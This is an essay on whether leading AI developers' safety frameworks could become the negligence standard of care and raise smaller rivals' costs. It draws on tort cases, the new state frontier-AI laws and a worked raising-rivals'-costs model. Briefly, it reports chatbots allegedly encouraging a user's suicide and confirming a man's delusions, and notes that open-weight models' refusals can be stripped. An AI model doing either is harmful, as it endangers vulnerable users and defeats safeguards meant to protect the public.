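# Whether leading AI developers can use safety custom to raise rivals' costs

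## Reasonable care, industry custom and AI safety frameworks

Negligence is the part of United States tort law that makes people and companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness. To decide whether a company was careless, a court can look at how other companies in the same industry behave. A few leading AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have the strongest models and the largest revenue, and publish policies describing how they test and restrict those models. Their practice could therefore become the standard by which courts judge other developers. Whether they could use that standard to raise their rivals' costs depends first on how negligence law treats common practice.

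Suppose a lab with forty employees releases a model, and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that wrecks the control equipment of a bottling plant. The plant's owner cannot find the criminal, so he sues the lab. An expert testifies that the large labs would have tested the model for hacking ability before release and blocked such requests. The lab answers that no law required these tests, that labs of its size do not run them, and that it could not have afforded them. How much weight should the expert's testimony get?

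The case is invented but not far-fetched. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a developer that releases a model without carefully checking its potential for misuse, and someone then uses it to build a destructive worm. They think the developer is plausibly liable under existing law, but concede that courts had decided little, if anything, about general-purpose models. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) reports that courts have since begun considering a first major batch of suits, prominently including suits over suicides that plaintiffs blame on chatbots. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for such claims. Custom would matter much less under strict liability, which applies regardless of how careful the defendant was.

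### What the plaintiff has to prove

The plant's owner must show that every element of negligence is more likely than not to be true. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) lists the elements as a duty of care owed to the plaintiff, a breach of that duty, and a resulting injury that the law compensates. Duty is usually easy to establish, because modern courts treat it as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. The injury normally has to be bodily harm or property damage. Lost profits alone are often not enough, so the wrecked equipment matters in the example.

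Causation is harder for the plaintiff to prove. The plaintiff has to show that the damage would not have happened without the lab's conduct, and that the link between them was not too remote or unforeseeable. Here the damage to the plant also depended on a criminal's decision. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to let such a decision cut off liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it, and AI companies' own warnings about misuse make it easier to foresee. The leading developers' published policies may therefore count against the small lab on causation, before the court considers how careful the lab was. Some courts may still reject the claim, as some have rejected claims against gun makers.

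If the claim survives, the next issue is breach, which depends on whether the developer took reasonable care, meaning the precautions a reasonable person or firm would take in the circumstances. The test is objective. Choi compares it to driving, where a newly licensed teenager and a professional racer face the same standard, and concludes that an unpaid hobbyist who builds a model must know whatever a reasonably prudent AI modeller would know. Even small or new developers are expected to know common techniques. Reasonable care does depend on the type of model, its use and market conditions, and developers don't have to adopt cutting-edge research that practitioners have not yet taken up.

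The best-known attempt to turn reasonable care into a calculation comes from an accident in New York harbour. In January 1944 six barges broke from their moorings and a tanker's propeller holed one of them, the *Anna C*. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore the day before and nobody was on board to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and left the owner to bear part of the loss. The owner's duty, wrote Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, depends on the probability of the accident (P), the gravity of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent when

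B < P × L

Suppose the small lab would have to spend $400,000 a year to test its model for hacking ability and add a filter, and that this would remove a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an attack that does $60 million of damage. The expected damage, P × L, is then $600,000. This exceeds the cost of the precaution, B, so the lab is negligent if it skips it. If the chance were 1 in 200, P × L would be $300,000 and the lab may reasonably do without the precaution.

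Revenue does not appear in the formula. A burden of $400,000 counts the same for a lab that earns $2 million a year as for one that earns $20 billion, though it might close the small lab and would barely affect the large one. The burden may also be higher for the small lab. If it has to hire testers of a kind that the large lab already employs, its B might be $700,000, and on the original figures the formula would give the opposite result. It is uncertain how far a court applying an objective standard would accept the higher burden as a reason for the small lab to do less.

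All of this assumes that somebody knows P, but nobody knows it nearly that precisely for a new misuse of a new model. Custom is attractive partly because it offers a way around this problem. If many firms already pay for a precaution, it is evidently practicable, and other firms have had a chance to learn of it.

### *The T.J. Hooper*

Hand had dealt with custom fifteen years before the *Anna C* decision, in a case that most American law students still read in their first year. In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were each towing three barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. By noon the next day a gale was blowing. Off the New Jersey coast the last barge in each tow, loaded with coal, began to leak, and both sank after their crews had got off. The cargo owners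 sued the barge owner, who in turn sued over how the tugs were handled.

The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts at ten in the morning and ten in the evening. Four other tows had put in at the breakwater that afternoon because of the morning forecast, a falling barometer and one another's example. The evening forecast was worse, with winds becoming "fresh to strong", but neither tug's master heard it. The only receivers aboard were the masters' private sets, which Hand called partly a toy, and they were out of order. In the trial court, where the case was called *New England Coal and Coke Co v Northern Barge Corp*, the tugs' owner had argued that the weather gave no cause for alarm until the tows were far past the breakwater, and that turning back in the storm would have been extremely hazardous.

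In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held a tug owner liable for not equipping its tugs with adequate radio receivers, even though the trade had not generally adopted them. The appeals court accepted that turning back was a doubtful choice once the storm had broken, but found the tugs at fault for not having the forecast. Hand found that "one line alone" supplied its tugs with receivers, while the others left the matter to their crews, if they thought about it at all. Yet an adequate set cost little and worked reliably if someone looked after it, and a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges had little power to manoeuvre. Hand reasoned that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and that courts must decide what care requires. The tugs' owner shared the liability with the owner of the barges, whose pumps had failed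 in weather they should have withstood.

Lawyers cite the case to show that an entire industry can be negligent. But Hand also wrote that there was "no custom at all" about receivers, since some tugs had them and some did not, and that where some had thought the device necessary, "they were right, and the others too slack". This passage is more threatening to the forty-person lab, because it suggests that the plaintiff need not prove a custom of testing for hacking ability. It might be enough to show that one careful competitor ran such tests, if they are cheap and available.

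The conclusion depends heavily on that "if". A radio was an off-the-shelf device of known value, and four tows had taken shelter, which showed that prudent masters considered the weather dangerous. A test for dangerous capabilities in a new model may be expensive, and experts may disagree about what a given score means. The decision also applied federal admiralty law and rested formally on the tugs' unseaworthiness, so it is persuasive but not binding in state courts, which make most tort law.

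### Custom as evidence

The usual modern statement of the rule is section 13 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practitioners. Under section 13, compliance with custom is evidence that the defendant was not negligent but "does not preclude a finding of negligence", as quoted in H2O's teaching casebook *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*. A departure from custom that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but does not require a jury to find it. Judges in New Mexico similarly instruct jurors that compliance is evidence of ordinary care, "but it is not conclusive", according to the wording published by NMOneSource.

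A custom need not be universal to count, and it can come from a private document. The New York Appellate Digest (2022) reports a case in which an engineer had measured how slippery a staircase was. The appeals court held that the engineer should have had the chance to explain the standards of the American Society for Testing Materials, a private body, even though they were not law. If the standards represented the general custom of the industry, the jury could treat a departure from them as "some evidence of negligence". The bottling plant's expert would try to use the large labs' practice in much the same way.

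Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported decisions in which technical standards figured and found that compliance almost never settled a case and that noncompliance was rarely enough by itself. The two statements are compatible, since evidence can be strong without being decisive, but the survey would help a small lab's lawyer. Courts ask whether a standard was meant for the kind of defendant being sued, and some have excluded workplace rules written for employers from suits against manufacturers. They are also wary of using a later standard to show what an industry knew earlier, although they may admit it to show that a precaution was feasible.

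Hurwitz and Lu give another reason to discount AI customs in particular. Custom deserves respect because it reflects experience, and a new technology has had little time to accumulate any. (They attribute the phrase "collective and cumulative learning" to Hand's opinion, where it does not appear, but their argument does not depend on it.) The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* says that courts already use voluntary frameworks, such as the one on AI risk from the federal standards agency NIST, to define the standard of care. But Hurwitz and Lu report that courts have adopted few of these frameworks, and their account is better documented.

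Section 13 also refers to the custom of "others in like circumstances", and much of the argument in the bottling-plant case would be about those words. The expert would say that anyone who releases a model capable of writing such a worm is in like circumstances. The lab would cite its size and argue that it should be compared with labs that resemble it.

In medicine, by contrast, the profession's custom itself sets the standard, and a doctor who follows a recognised minority school of thought is not negligent merely because the majority disagrees. Choi suggests that this "customary care" standard may suit AI better than a single reasonableness test while practice is still unsettled. A small developer could then argue that it belongs to a different school. But according to Hurwitz and Lu, courts mostly reserve this treatment for licensed, self-regulating professions, and computer science is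 not one of them.

### What a safety framework contains

The expert's most convenient evidence would be the leading developers' safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will then apply. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks.

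Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as excerpted by METR, has a typical structure. It sets two thresholds in each of three risk categories, which are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its capabilities significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm. In biology, for example, it would give a novice with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model reaches "Critical" when its capabilities open a new kind of route to severe harm. Safeguards must then be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

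The frameworks mostly agree on the point at issue in the example. According to METR's comparison, every framework except that of the Korean company Naver lists cyberattacks or malware among the risks it covers. All twelve provide for safeguards on deployment, and nine state conditions under which the developer would halt a release. This agreement doesn't by itself establish a custom, because the frameworks record what companies say they will do rather than what they do. The expert would also need evidence of actual testing. Some commitments are also so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve developers' documents.

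The form in which a developer releases its model matters too. Users reach a hosted model only through the servers of the developer or its partners. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Hosting lets a developer watch for malicious use, filter requests and answers, and cut off a user. With open weights, as AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) explains, others can strip out a model's refusals, sometimes with trivial ease, and the developer may be unable to withdraw the model once it is in circulation. After OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, hundreds of versions without refusals appeared, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

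Open developers are still subject to negligence law. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, traces the idea of an exemption to the discredited doctrine that charities could not be sued, and argues that giving something away does not remove the duty of care. It is less clear which custom would be used to measure an open developer's care, since Transformer finds no shared standards for deciding when to release weights. An expert who needs a benchmark is likely to borrow one from hosted models, and the AI Frontiers commentary objects that closed-source practice already determines most of the "nascent customs" in the field.

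### Two opposite worries

One worry is that custom will settle too high, or in a form that only some developers can meet. Monitoring every user's requests would be routine for a company with servers and a security team, but out of reach for one that publishes its model's weights. A small firm that is technically able to comply may still lack the staff. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) makes that point about state legislation, which large labs have whole compliance teams to handle, and it applies to custom too. Leading developers might produce this result unintentionally, if they publish what they do and others, eventually including legislators, copy it. They might also seek it in order to raise rivals' costs, profiting because competitors' costs rise more than their own. Evidence that a custom burdens small firms does not show whether leading developers intended it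 to.

The opposite worry is that the custom will be too low. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a "contagion effect", in which one company's irresponsible practice weakens the others' incentive to be careful. The 2025 grading shows room for improvement, since a developer that adopted the best practice found anywhere among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can find that an industry's custom falls short of reasonable care, but only after someone has been harmed and sued, and jurors may hesitate to call a whole trade careless when every expert in it works the same way.

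Both worries can be justified for the same custom. It might require a long published policy and staff to maintain it, which a forty-person lab would struggle to afford, and still leave the thresholds so vague that they never stop a release.

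## How one developer's framework can become the measure of another's care

A safety framework is at first one company's statement about its own models. Before it can count against the forty-person lab in the bottling-plant case, other companies have to adopt something similar, and an expert has to persuade a court that this is now normal practice and that the lab should have known of it. Legislatures can speed this up by requiring frameworks from the largest developers. Any of these steps can fail. So far, adoption and legislation are well advanced, but courts have barely begun to consider the question.

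### How the frameworks spread

METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Late that year, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Both companies belong to the Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary, unenforceable commitments to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR had counted twelve published frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not published one.

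The companies copied one another's structure more closely than their content. Of the twelve frameworks METR examined, eleven cover protecting model weights from theft, and nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Only eight state when the developer would halt a model's development, and only seven commit the developer to tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. NVIDIA and Cohere focus on risks in particular fields of use, while most of the others focus on catastrophes.

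The Forum describes a typical framework as having two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one when it has an ability that could enable extreme harm, and the developer must then examine it more closely and add safeguards. The other threshold determines whether the model, with those safeguards, is safe enough to release or train further. The Forum's members broadly agree that frameworks should cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously against human wishes. But some members compare a model with the tools that existed at a fixed date, and others with whatever is already available, including competitors' models.

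This difference can decide whether a release goes ahead. Suppose a model gives a novice much more help with a known pathogen than anything available in 2021, but no more than a model that a competitor released last month. OpenAI's framework, which uses the tools of 2021 for comparison, would require safeguards, but a framework that counts only the additional risk might not. The Forum calls the choice an open question and suggests that harmonised practice across the industry might help resolve it. If its members settled on one method, an expert witness could cite a much more precise custom than exists today.

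### What the new statutes require

Three American states now require the largest developers to have a framework. California's SB 53 (2025) places its main duties on any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors. It must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A company above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold has lighter duties. It must publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the forty-person lab's models fall below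 the computing threshold, it has none of these duties.

The other two states copied California. New York amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to bring it closer to the Californian law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same two thresholds. From 2028 it will require a framework and a yearly independent third-party audit, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes as a first for a US state AI law. A violation can cost a developer up to $1 million in California, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million in New York and Illinois.

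Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws have created "a de facto national compliance standard", because the developers they cover will operate both in those states and in the rest of the country. That seems right for developers above the thresholds, but it doesn't follow that the laws set a standard for anyone else.

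As *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American figure, and it applies regardless of the developer's revenue. The Act's Code of Practice, which METR excerpts, commits its signatories to defining measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. An American negligence court would have little reason to apply the Code directly, but if companies change how they test their models worldwide to satisfy it, an expert could testify about the change.

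### Keeping one's own promises and matching someone else's

The American statutes hold each developer to its own framework. If OpenAI promises a certain test and skips it, California's attorney general can seek a penalty, but the penalty clause doesn't allow a case against Anthropic for omitting the same test if Anthropic never promised it. A developer can reduce its exposure to penalties by promising less, as long as its framework still covers the required subjects.

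One requirement does refer to other companies. In all three states, the framework must describe how the developer incorporates what New York calls "industry consensus best practices". This requires developers to describe their approach to common practice, but not to adopt it. As Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes, Illinois also encourages, but does not require, developers to match industry best practice in what they disclose about each model. California has the same provision.

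The bottling plant's owner cannot sue under these laws in any case. New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits for violations. California has no equally explicit bar, according to Wilson Sonsini, but only its attorney general can seek the penalties. But the California and New York laws leave every other legal duty in place, including the duty of reasonable care, so a small developer cannot defend itself merely by showing that it falls below the thresholds. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that even full compliance with a regulation does not usually protect a company from a negligence claim, unless the legislature has provided for that.

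Both sides in the bottling-plant case could quote California's statute. The plant's lawyer would want the jury to hear the legislature's finding that the major developers had already established frameworks "as an industry best practice". The lab's lawyer would answer with the finding that the law should follow the most advanced research "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

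The lab's lawyer could also point out that SB 53 concerns a different kind of event. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The worm in the example did $60 million of damage and a criminal directed it, so it meets neither condition.

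### What a court asks about a practice

In *Trimarco v. Klein*, a case about a shower door, New York's highest court set out how a plaintiff can use custom. In July 1976 Vincent Trimarco was sliding open the glass bathtub door in his rented apartment when it shattered and cut him severely. The door was ordinary glass, though it looked to him and his wife like safety glass. A jury awarded him $240,000, after deducting 40 per cent for his own carelessness. An intermediate appeals court had dismissed the case. It reasoned that the landlords had no duty to replace the glass, because "one is not obliged to use the best methods" and no complaint or earlier accident had warned them of the danger.

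The highest court disagreed about the duty. Judge Fuchsberg (1982), in *Trimarco v. Klein*, held that Trimarco had presented enough evidence of custom for a jury to find the landlords negligent. An expert testified that shatterproof glass had been in common use for bathtub enclosures since the early 1950s. Safety organisations and federal agencies had published warnings about plain glass. Even the landlords' own managing agent agreed that since at least 1965 landlords who installed or replaced shower glass had customarily used plastic or safety glass.

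Fuchsberg wrote that a custom must be "fairly well defined and in the same calling or business", so that the defendant either knew of it or was careless not to. Much would therefore depend on how the court in the bottling-plant case defined the lab's business. Companies with frameworks make up a large part of the business of training the world's most capable models, but only a small minority of the companies that release language models of any kind.

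The expert would also have to define the custom clearly enough for someone to follow it. "Having a safety framework" is too vague because the frameworks differ so much. "Testing a model for hacking ability before release" is better, although the lab could still ask which tests it should have run and what score should have stopped the release.

The practice also has to address the hazard that caused the injury. The warnings in Trimarco's case were about people cutting themselves on shower doors, which is what happened to him. The frameworks mostly address catastrophes, so a test designed to find models that could disable a national power grid might well pass a model that can wreck one bottling plant. The lab could then also contest causation by arguing that the leading developers' test would not have prevented the injury.

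The same difficulty would arise in many current AI suits. Ramakrishnan lists a series of complaints against OpenAI. In one, *Raine v. OpenAI*, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a young user's suicide. In another, brought by First County Bank, a chatbot allegedly confirmed a man's delusions about his mother, whom he killed. METR's table of threats covered by the twelve frameworks does not include suicide or self-harm by a user. These plaintiffs would get little help from the frameworks and would do better to ask how rival chatbots respond to a user in crisis.

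*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first of these suits to produce a substantial ruling, did not reach a verdict on reasonable care. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss it, which only allowed the claim to proceed, and by January 2026 Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle it along with four related cases. Ramakrishnan also proposes a rule that would make rivals' practice less important to plaintiffs. Under it, courts would let the jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, such as a model urging a child to commit suicide. The rule would not help the bottling plant's owner, because the model that wrote the worm did what its user asked.

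Finally, the court considers whether the defendant could have taken the precaution. Fuchsberg mentioned the "modest cost and ready availability" of safety glass. Hacking tests are a harder case, because a company may need specialists to run them and interpret the results. They are more comparable to safety glass if outside firms sell them at a price a small lab can pay.

Even then, the jury must decide whether the custom itself is reasonable, since customs, in Fuchsberg's words, "run the gamut of merit like everything else".

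### How a custom can outgrow the statute behind it

Although Trimarco won his argument about custom, the judgment in his favor did not stand. New York had passed a law requiring safety glazing in bathrooms, but it applied only to glass installed after 1 July 1973. The trial judge told the jury about the law, while warning that it did not apply to existing doors such as Trimarco's. Fuchsberg held that the jury should not have heard about the law at all, because it protected only tenants with newer glass, and ordered a new trial on liability.

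A judge who followed this reasoning might keep SB 53 from the jury in the bottling-plant case, since the statute doesn't apply to the forty-person lab. But Fuchsberg also said, in a remark that favours the plaintiff, that installations made after the law took effect "could have counted numerically" as evidence of a developing custom, even though the law itself had to be excluded. By the same logic, an expert could describe the tests that large developers now run because California requires them to have and follow a framework. A small developer below the statute's thresholds would then avoid its penalties but could still be held to a custom that the statute had helped to create.

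The lab could respond that SB 53 is limited by which companies it binds, whereas the glazing law was limited by which tenants it protected. A court might take SB 53's limit as a sign that the legislature thought less care was enough from smaller firms. The lab could also argue that practice under legal compulsion is weak evidence of what a prudent company would choose. Fuchsberg's main reason for respecting custom was that it reflects "the judgment and experience and conduct of many", and a company that tests its models to avoid a penalty is following the legislature's judgment rather than its own. No AI case has yet tested either argument, and courts outside New York need not follow *Trimarco*.

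### When one leader's practice may be enough

A plaintiff who cannot prove a custom may still be able to use a single company's practice as evidence that a precaution is feasible. The trial judge in *Trimarco* told the jury that one landlord's safer practice does not establish a standard, and Fuchsberg approved the instruction. But he also wrote that custom bears directly on feasibility, because it shows that a precaution actually works and that people can readily adopt it. One company's experience can show the same thing, though less convincingly. The court in *The T.J. Hooper* relied largely on such evidence, since only one tug line supplied its boats with radios.

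Evidence of this kind proves less than a custom does. It shows that the precaution is possible, but the plaintiff still has to show that it was worth its cost. In the earlier example, testing and a filter cost $400,000 a year and prevented $600,000 of expected damage. If a leading developer had published results showing that the same filter stops only half of the dangerous requests, those results would help the defendant. The lab's filter would then prevent only $300,000 of expected damage, so the lab could reasonably do without it.

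This limits what a leading developer could achieve by adopting an extravagant precaution in the hope that courts would impose it on everyone. If the precaution costs more than the harm it prevents, courts should not find other companies negligent for omitting it just because one rich company pays for it. Small developers face a more serious risk from a precaution that is worth its cost but that a large company can carry out much more cheaply.

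Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force", because American courts ask what is reasonable, not just what is common. A plaintiff can therefore rely on a good standard that few companies follow, but their conclusion is too strong, because Hurwitz and Lu found that courts had adopted few of these frameworks.

### Pressure outside the courtroom

Few developers will learn what reasonable care requires by taking a case to verdict. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the great majority of viable tort claims settle, and that a final judgment can take years or even decades. A small lab is more likely to see the leading developers' practice cited in a demand letter or in its own lawyer's advice. If the letter exaggerates how far that practice binds the lab, and the lab settles, no court will correct the exaggeration.

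Expert witnesses are one way to apply this pressure, and courts give them considerable latitude. In *Munzer v Town of Hempstead*, a New York appeals court, citing *Trimarco*, ordered a new trial after the trial judge limited the testimony of a consultant in sports and recreational safety. A lab's lawyer therefore could not count on keeping evidence of the large developers' practice from the jury, although the lab could call its own expert.

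Insurers and customers could apply pressure much earlier. An insurer might ask on its application form whether a developer tests for dangerous capabilities, and a bank might ask the same of every company that offers it a model. Developers would then face pressure to adopt the practice without any court having approved it. For AI, this is still largely conjecture. The evidence Kierans and colleagues cite comes from nuclear power, where Decker and Rauhut found that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge operators on their governance as a whole, not just on whether they meet the regulatory minimum. But nuclear operators are few and heavily regulated. An AI insurer might exclude the risks it can't price, and a customer might prefer the cheaper model.

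Uncertainty about what a jury will do can also make a developer take more care than the law requires. Suppose the lab faces a 1 in 50 yearly chance of an attack that does $60 million of damage, and a $400,000 filter would reduce this to 3 in 200. The filter prevents $300,000 of expected damage a year, so under Hand's formula the lab may leave it out. But suppose also that a lab without the filter would lose half of the resulting lawsuits, while a lab with the filter would win them all. Without the filter, the lab's expected liability is

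1/50 × 1/2 × $60 million = $600,000 a year

The filter removes all of this for $400,000. In principle the lab should pay only for attacks the filter would have stopped. If juries could reliably identify those attacks, the lab's expected liability would be only $150,000. Juries often can't, so the cautious choice is to buy a filter that reasonable care does not require.

A small company may have less reason to be cautious because, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, a company cannot pay more in damages than it has. If the lab has only $20 million to lose, its expected liability without the filter falls to $200,000 a year, and it would save money by going without it. The pressure to take excessive precautions is therefore strongest for companies with a lot to lose, and these are usually the companies that others copy.

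The precautions those companies take can then raise the standard for everyone. Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, calls this "doctrinal feedback" and applies it to medicine. Doctors who fear lawsuits do more than the law requires. Courts look at what doctors do to decide what the law requires, so the extra care becomes ordinary care. Cautious doctors must then do even more to feel safe, and the cycle repeats. Gibson argues that this cycle has led courts to demand an unreasonable amount of care from doctors, and that the same thing can happen in very different fields.

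In AI, the cycle might begin when a leading developer tests each model for two weeks. A competitor's lawyers then advise three weeks, to be safe. Once several large companies take three weeks, an expert can testify that three weeks is normal, and a lab that takes two looks careless. This can happen without any of these companies thinking about smaller rivals, so a longer customary testing period is poor evidence that anyone meant to raise those rivals' costs.

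The effect may be weaker in AI than in medicine. The profession's custom largely defines a doctor's legal duty, but for an AI developer custom is only evidence, and a jury can reject three weeks of testing as excessive. Doctors are often paid for extra tests, while a developer that delays a release may lose customers to a faster competitor. That competition could reduce customary testing rather than increase it.

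### Custom and new methods

Relying on custom may also discourage developers from finding better ways to make models safe. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue in *Torts and Innovation* that when courts use conventional technology as the benchmark, they in effect tax innovators and subsidise those who copy existing methods. Suppose the forty-person lab, instead of filtering requests, removes material about malicious code from the training data so that the model never learns to write a worm. If the method fails once, the lab must defend an unfamiliar technique before a jury, while a competitor whose conventional filter failed just as badly could point out that everyone uses one. A careful lab might therefore choose the filter even if it believed its own method was safer.

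This argument is especially strong if the leading developers' methods become the benchmark, because those developers would then have a legal advantage over any rival with a different approach, whether or not they wanted one. But the advantage is incomplete because custom is not conclusive. A rival can present evidence that its method prevents at least as much harm as a filter. If the new method proves both cheap and effective, the reasoning of *The T.J. Hooper* begins to count against companies that keep the old one, and an innovator with good test results could in time make its larger competitors look careless.

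*Torts v. Technology* (Henderson 2016) takes a more favourable view of tort law's record, arguing that the law has given new technology "substantial breathing room". For example, if sellers market a product properly and consumers choose it knowingly, courts refuse to hear product liability claims that the entire category is defective, even for a risky product such as trampolines. That would give a developer some protection against claims from customers who had accepted a model's risks, but less against a claim from the owner of the bottling plant, who never chose to use the model.

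The lab would also have to produce evidence for its method. A company that copies the leading developers can rely partly on others' testing and published results, but one with a new method has to pay for its own. The burden is lighter if the lab measured the method's performance before release and kept the records, since it could then show the jury what it knew at the time.

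## How a firm profits by raising its rivals' costs

If courts measured every developer's care against the leading developers' practice, smaller developers would have to spend more on safety. The leading developers would have to keep paying for the practice too, so they might not gain. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a firm can profit from a change that raises its own costs if the change also raises its competitors' costs and increases the market price enough.

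### Why it can work better than a price war

The older theory of how a large firm drives out small ones is predatory pricing. The firm sells below cost until its rivals close, then raises its price to recover its losses. This is risky because the losses come first and the later profits may never arrive. The large firm also loses the most money during the price war because it has the most sales.

Salop and Scheffman argue that raising rivals' costs avoids these problems. A rival with higher costs sells less straight away, even if it never closes, so the large firm can raise its price or its market share at once. It doesn't need a reserve of cash to outlast its rivals. One of their examples, a mandatory product standard, may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the large firm. These strategies can also be hard to reverse, which makes them more credible as threats. The forty-person lab in the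 bottling-plant case might survive a price war by cutting back for a year, but a custom would apply to every model it released.

Buyers also fare differently. A price war gives them low prices for a while, whereas higher costs usually mean higher prices from the start.

Raising rivals' costs is profitable for a large firm if, at its current output, the market price rises by more than its own average cost. The firm then earns more on each unit and sells just as many. It can usually increase its profit further by adjusting its output.

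### A worked illustration

The numbers in this illustration are invented. One large developer and a group of small ones sell an interchangeable AI service. At a price of P, buyers want Q = 100 − P units. The small developers together supply P − f units, where f is the cost of their first unit, and each further unit costs them a little more. The large developer's cost is d for every unit. It sells whatever the small ones leave, which is

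(100 − P) − (P − f) = 100 + f − 2P

Its profit is this quantity multiplied by its margin, P − d. The most profitable price is (100 + f + 2d)/4, and the resulting profit is

(100 + f − 2d)² / 8

Suppose that f and d both start at 20, and that a safety custom then adds 10 to the small developers' unit cost. The table compares a custom that adds 2 to the large developer's unit cost with one that adds 6.

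| | No custom | Custom adds 2 to d | Custom adds 6 to d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developers' cost (f) | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Large developer's cost (d) | 20 | 22 | 26 |
| Price | 40 | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| Large developer's output | 40 | 43 | 39 |
| Large developer's profit | 800 | 924.5 | 760.5 |
| Small developers' output | 20 | 13.5 | 15.5 |

If the large developer kept its output at 40, either custom would raise the price from 40 to 45. If the custom raises the developer's own cost by only 2, its margin grows from 20 to 23 and its profit reaches 920. It gains another 4.5 by charging slightly less than 45 and selling three more units. If the custom raises its cost by 6, its margin falls to 19, and the custom hurts it as well as its rivals.

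In this market the strategy pays only if the small developers' unit cost rises by more than twice the large developer's. The factor of two comes from the assumption that buyers and small developers respond equally to price. More generally, suppose that a price rise of 1 leads small developers to supply s more units and buyers to buy b fewer. At unchanged output for the large developer, a cost increase of Δf for its rivals then raises the price by

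Δf × s / (s + b)

Here s and b are both 1, so half of the increase reaches the price. If small developers could expand very easily, s would be large and nearly all of the increase would reach the price. If they could barely expand, with s at 1 and b at 9, only a tenth would reach it. For the large developer to profit, the custom would then have to cost small developers more than ten times as much per unit as it cost the large one. A leading developer therefore has little to gain from burdening labs that barely affect its prices.

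The model also understates the strategy's risk. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) first analyses a version in which the firm directly controls whatever raises everyone's costs. An AI developer can only adopt a precaution and hope that courts will expect the same of others. If it spends the extra 2 per unit and its rivals never have to follow, its profit falls from 800 to 722. It risks losing 78 to gain 124.5, so the strategy raises its expected profit only if the chance that the custom will bind its rivals is more than about 39 per cent.

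By contrast, a developer that already pays for the precaution, perhaps because it fears lawsuits, earns 722 when its rivals do without the precaution and 924.5 when they have to take it too. It therefore has a financial reason to call its own practice the industry standard. But it might do that anyway if it believed the practice was right, so such statements are weak evidence of its motive.

Raising rivals' costs has less predictable effects outside simple examples. Salop and Scheffman show that a profitable cost-raising strategy can lower the price if it makes the remaining small firms respond more strongly to price changes. It can also help the rivals whose costs it raises. Suppose small firms can at first supply any amount at a constant low cost, which stops the large firm from charging more. If their costs then begin to rise as they expand, the large firm can cut its output and raise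 its price, and the small firms may sell more and earn more. Salop and Scheffman remark that such conduct might be better called collusive than predatory.

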